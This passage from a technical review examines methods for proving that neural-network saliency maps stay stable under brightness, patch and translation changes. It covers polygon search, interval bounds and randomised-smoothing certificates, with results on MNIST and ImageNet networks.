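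2. For each neuron that could switch within the range, use linear programming to check whether its switching line forms an edge of the polygon. If it does, add the polygon on the other side to the queue.
3. Calculate the smallest and largest inconsistency in the polygon and compare them with the threshold.
4. Give priority to polygons farther out along a straight line from the original image, until one is on or near the threshold.
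5. From there, follow the boundary and stop expanding from polygons that are well below or above the threshold.

The inconsistency of a ReLU network can jump past the threshold without equalling it in any polygon. The search therefore treats values within 0.2 of the threshold as near the boundary. In the two-pixel example, no polygon has an inconsistency within 0.2 of the threshold of 1, so the search expands through the passing polygons and stops at each failing one. This traces a boundary from $(p, b) = (0.8, 0)$ through $(0.3, 0.5)$ to $(0, 0.5)$.

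The search can also run into an enclave, a group of failing polygons surrounded by passing ones. Following the enclave's edge would only lead the search in a circle, so it leaves the edge and continues outwards if it finds a reachable polygon farther out along the line.

### What the completeness theorem promises

Munakata and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning that its verdict on every polygon it visits is correct. Completeness is conditional on the outermost boundary separating the original image from the opposite corner of the range, where every change is at full strength. If it does, the search is certain to explore that boundary. The boundary in the two-pixel example meets this condition.

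The theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will find failures that fill only one of the other corners, such as where the patch is strong and there is little darkening, or that it will find every enclave. A tester who knows the outermost boundary therefore can't assume that every combination inside it is safe. Ruling out enclaves requires visiting all the polygons.

Each proof also covers just one image, one patch position and one direction of shift. It shows whether the map obeys the tester's rule, but the rule itself may be wrong, which is a real concern for dense patches. The 2022 version of the paper by Munakata and colleagues adds that the method doesn't support max pooling.

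### Results on small networks

The evaluation used ten images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Munakata and colleagues tested three pairs of transformations on each image: brightness and patch, translation and patch, and translation and brightness. This gave 60 problems for each network size. They measured the L2 distance between raw gradients with a threshold of 3.0 and stopped each search after two hours. The four smallest networks were fully connected, with 2 to 16 layers, and the two largest were convolutional.

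| Neurons | Map robust | Map not robust | Map search timed out | Map search out of memory | Label robust | Label not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 35 | 11 | 0 | 16 | 44 |
| 200 | 19 | 27 | 14 | 0 | 17 | 43 |
| 400 | 30 | 13 | 17 | 0 | 14 | 46 |
| 800 | 28 | 3 | 28 | 1 | 17 | 43 |
| 2,028 | 15 | 4 | 33 | 8 | 16 | 44 |
| 14,824 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 4 | 0 |

"Robust" here means every polygon the search visited passed. The label search never timed out, but it also ran out of memory on 56 of the 60 problems for the largest network.

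At 100 neurons, the search that followed the boundary timed out on 11 problems, compared with 25 for a search through all the polygons. But the median time still grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and Munakata and colleagues accept that the method can't yet handle a network like VGG16. They suggest adding approximate verification, which is faster, but note that such methods fail close to the boundary.

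The 400-neuron results are surprising because 30 problems passed the map test and only 14 passed the label test. Maps are worth checking because a map can collapse while the label stays the same, but in at least 16 of these problems the label changed somewhere in the range while the search found no failure in the map. Munakata and colleagues also ran a search for both properties at once and again list 30 robust problems at this size. No more than 14 could have kept their label throughout, so that count probably reflects the maps alone.

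One possible explanation is that networks with small gradients pass the fixed threshold more easily. This is an inference, because Munakata and colleagues don't report how large the gradients were. With ten classes, maps of length 0.15 or less always pass a threshold of 3.0. From 100 to 800 neurons, map failures fell from 35 to 3 while label failures hardly changed, as would happen if the gradients shrank. Deeper networks might also have steadier maps, and timeouts became more common, leaving some of the answers unknown.

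Repeating the searches with a relative threshold would help distinguish between these explanations. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) uses one in a related test, dividing by the length of the original gradient.

### Does a collapsed map warn of errors?

Munakata and colleagues observed that when a change badly disrupts the saliency map, combining it with a second change tends to lead to more errors. If this holds generally, testers could check changes one at a time and use the maps to decide which combinations to examine.

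There is little evidence for this link. Munakata and colleagues give examples but do not report how often it holds. In at least 16 problems, the label changed but the test detected no map failure, so a map test with this threshold can miss errors, though the threshold itself may be the cause.

The correct class's lead over its rival might be a simpler warning sign that works as well as map inconsistency. Darkening a digit often reduces this lead, so a second change can more easily overturn the label. In the two-pixel example, darkening by 0.4 cuts the lead from 0.9 to 0.3 but leaves the map unchanged. A convincing test would apply single changes to many images, record both the inconsistency and the remaining lead, and check which better predicts errors when the changes are combined.

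### Bounding the gradient with intervals

Other researchers have proved that maps stay stable under small changes to the pixels. The method of Wicker and colleagues lets every pixel vary within an interval and passes the intervals forwards and backwards through the network to get a lower and an upper bound for each entry of the gradient. This takes about as much computation as four forward passes, far less than visiting polygons.

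These bounds can be loose. In the three-pixel network at $(1, 2, 1.99)$, suppose each pixel can vary by 0.02. The second neuron may then be on or off, so the bounds allow any value from 0 to 1 for the second and third entries of the map. They therefore allow $(1, 1, 1)$, although only $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$ actually occur. The method is sound, because every map that occurs lies within the bounds, but it can fail to prove a true claim.

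The bounds get looser in deeper networks. On their medical images, Wicker and colleagues got useful guarantees only for networks trained to keep the bounds narrow. On MNIST, each increase of 0.01 in the training interval lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. For fully connected MNIST networks, they could then prove that no possible image gives a map resembling a small square in a corner. That proof covers darkened and shifted digits, but it doesn't show that the map moves with the digit. The training pushes the network towards a constant gradient, which would produce the same map wherever the digit was.

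Later work uses such bounds to control what a network learns. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) penalise large gradients on pixels that people have marked as irrelevant, such as hospital tags on X-rays. The penalty covers a neighbourhood of each training image. One of their three variants uses a proven upper bound, while the others search for the worst case by random sampling or by following gradients. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) and *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) continue the work on formal guarantees for explanations. The consistency training of Jiao and colleagues deals directly with flips and other geometric changes but provides no proof.

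### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on much larger networks because it certifies a combination of the maps for many noisy copies of an image, rather than the map for the image itself. The noisy copies of two slightly different images have largely overlapping distributions, which limits how far their combined maps can differ.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They trace the approach to Levine and co-workers, who in 2019 certified a minimum top-k overlap between smoothed maps. For each of 100 noisy copies, Anani and colleagues record whether a pixel is among the top $K$ percent. If one answer has a probability above $\tau$, the pixel gets a certificate, and otherwise the method abstains. The answer then holds for every change to the image with an L2 length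 below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is 0.10. The sampling adds a small chance of error, which they set at 0.1 percent.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 map methods on five ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer. On ResNet-18, almost no pixels of the plain gradient map were certified. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the output, did much better. When plain gradients were computed at the last layer instead, nearly every pixel was certified, but the maps were almost constant grids that located objects no better than chance.

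In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) instead give a minimum cosine similarity for the whole map. They average the maps of images drawn evenly from a ball of radius $r$ around the original. If $h$ is this average, $M$ the largest possible length of a single map, $V_S$ the volume of the ball, and $V_U$ the volume that lies in only one of the two images' balls, their bound is

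$$\cos \ge \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + M^2 V_U^2 / V_S^2}}$$

On ImageNet, with changes of length up to 0.5, the bound was between 0.26 and 0.30 and took about 15 seconds per image to compute. Even if it holds as stated, this bound is weak, because the gradient maps of retrained copies of a network can be about that similar.

The formula also fails for some networks, because it treats the change in the map as perpendicular to the original map. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute the score $-|x - 0.5|$. For pixel values of 0.41 and 0.59 and $r = 0.1$, the averaged gradients are 0.9 and −0.9, so their cosine is −1, but under the formula it should be at least 0.45. Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 MNIST images for each setting and found no violation, so their figures are better read as experimental results than as guarantees.

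### Why small-noise certificates don't cover darkening or shifts

The certified changes are tiny compared with a change in lighting. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1, darkening each by one grey level out of 255 is a change of length

$$\frac{\sqrt{150528}}{255} \approx 1.52$$

This change is 15 times the radius that Anani and colleagues certify, although hardly anyone would notice it. Shifts are also large on this scale. Moving a single white dot one pixel on a black greyscale image is a change of length 1.41.

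These certificates prove that the map stays where it is, so a larger radius wouldn't make them suitable for translation. If the radius were large enough to include a digit's shifted copies, a correct map would move with the digit and fail the test, while a map stuck in one place would pass. A proof for translation has to compare the new map with a shifted copy of the old one, as Munakata and colleagues do.
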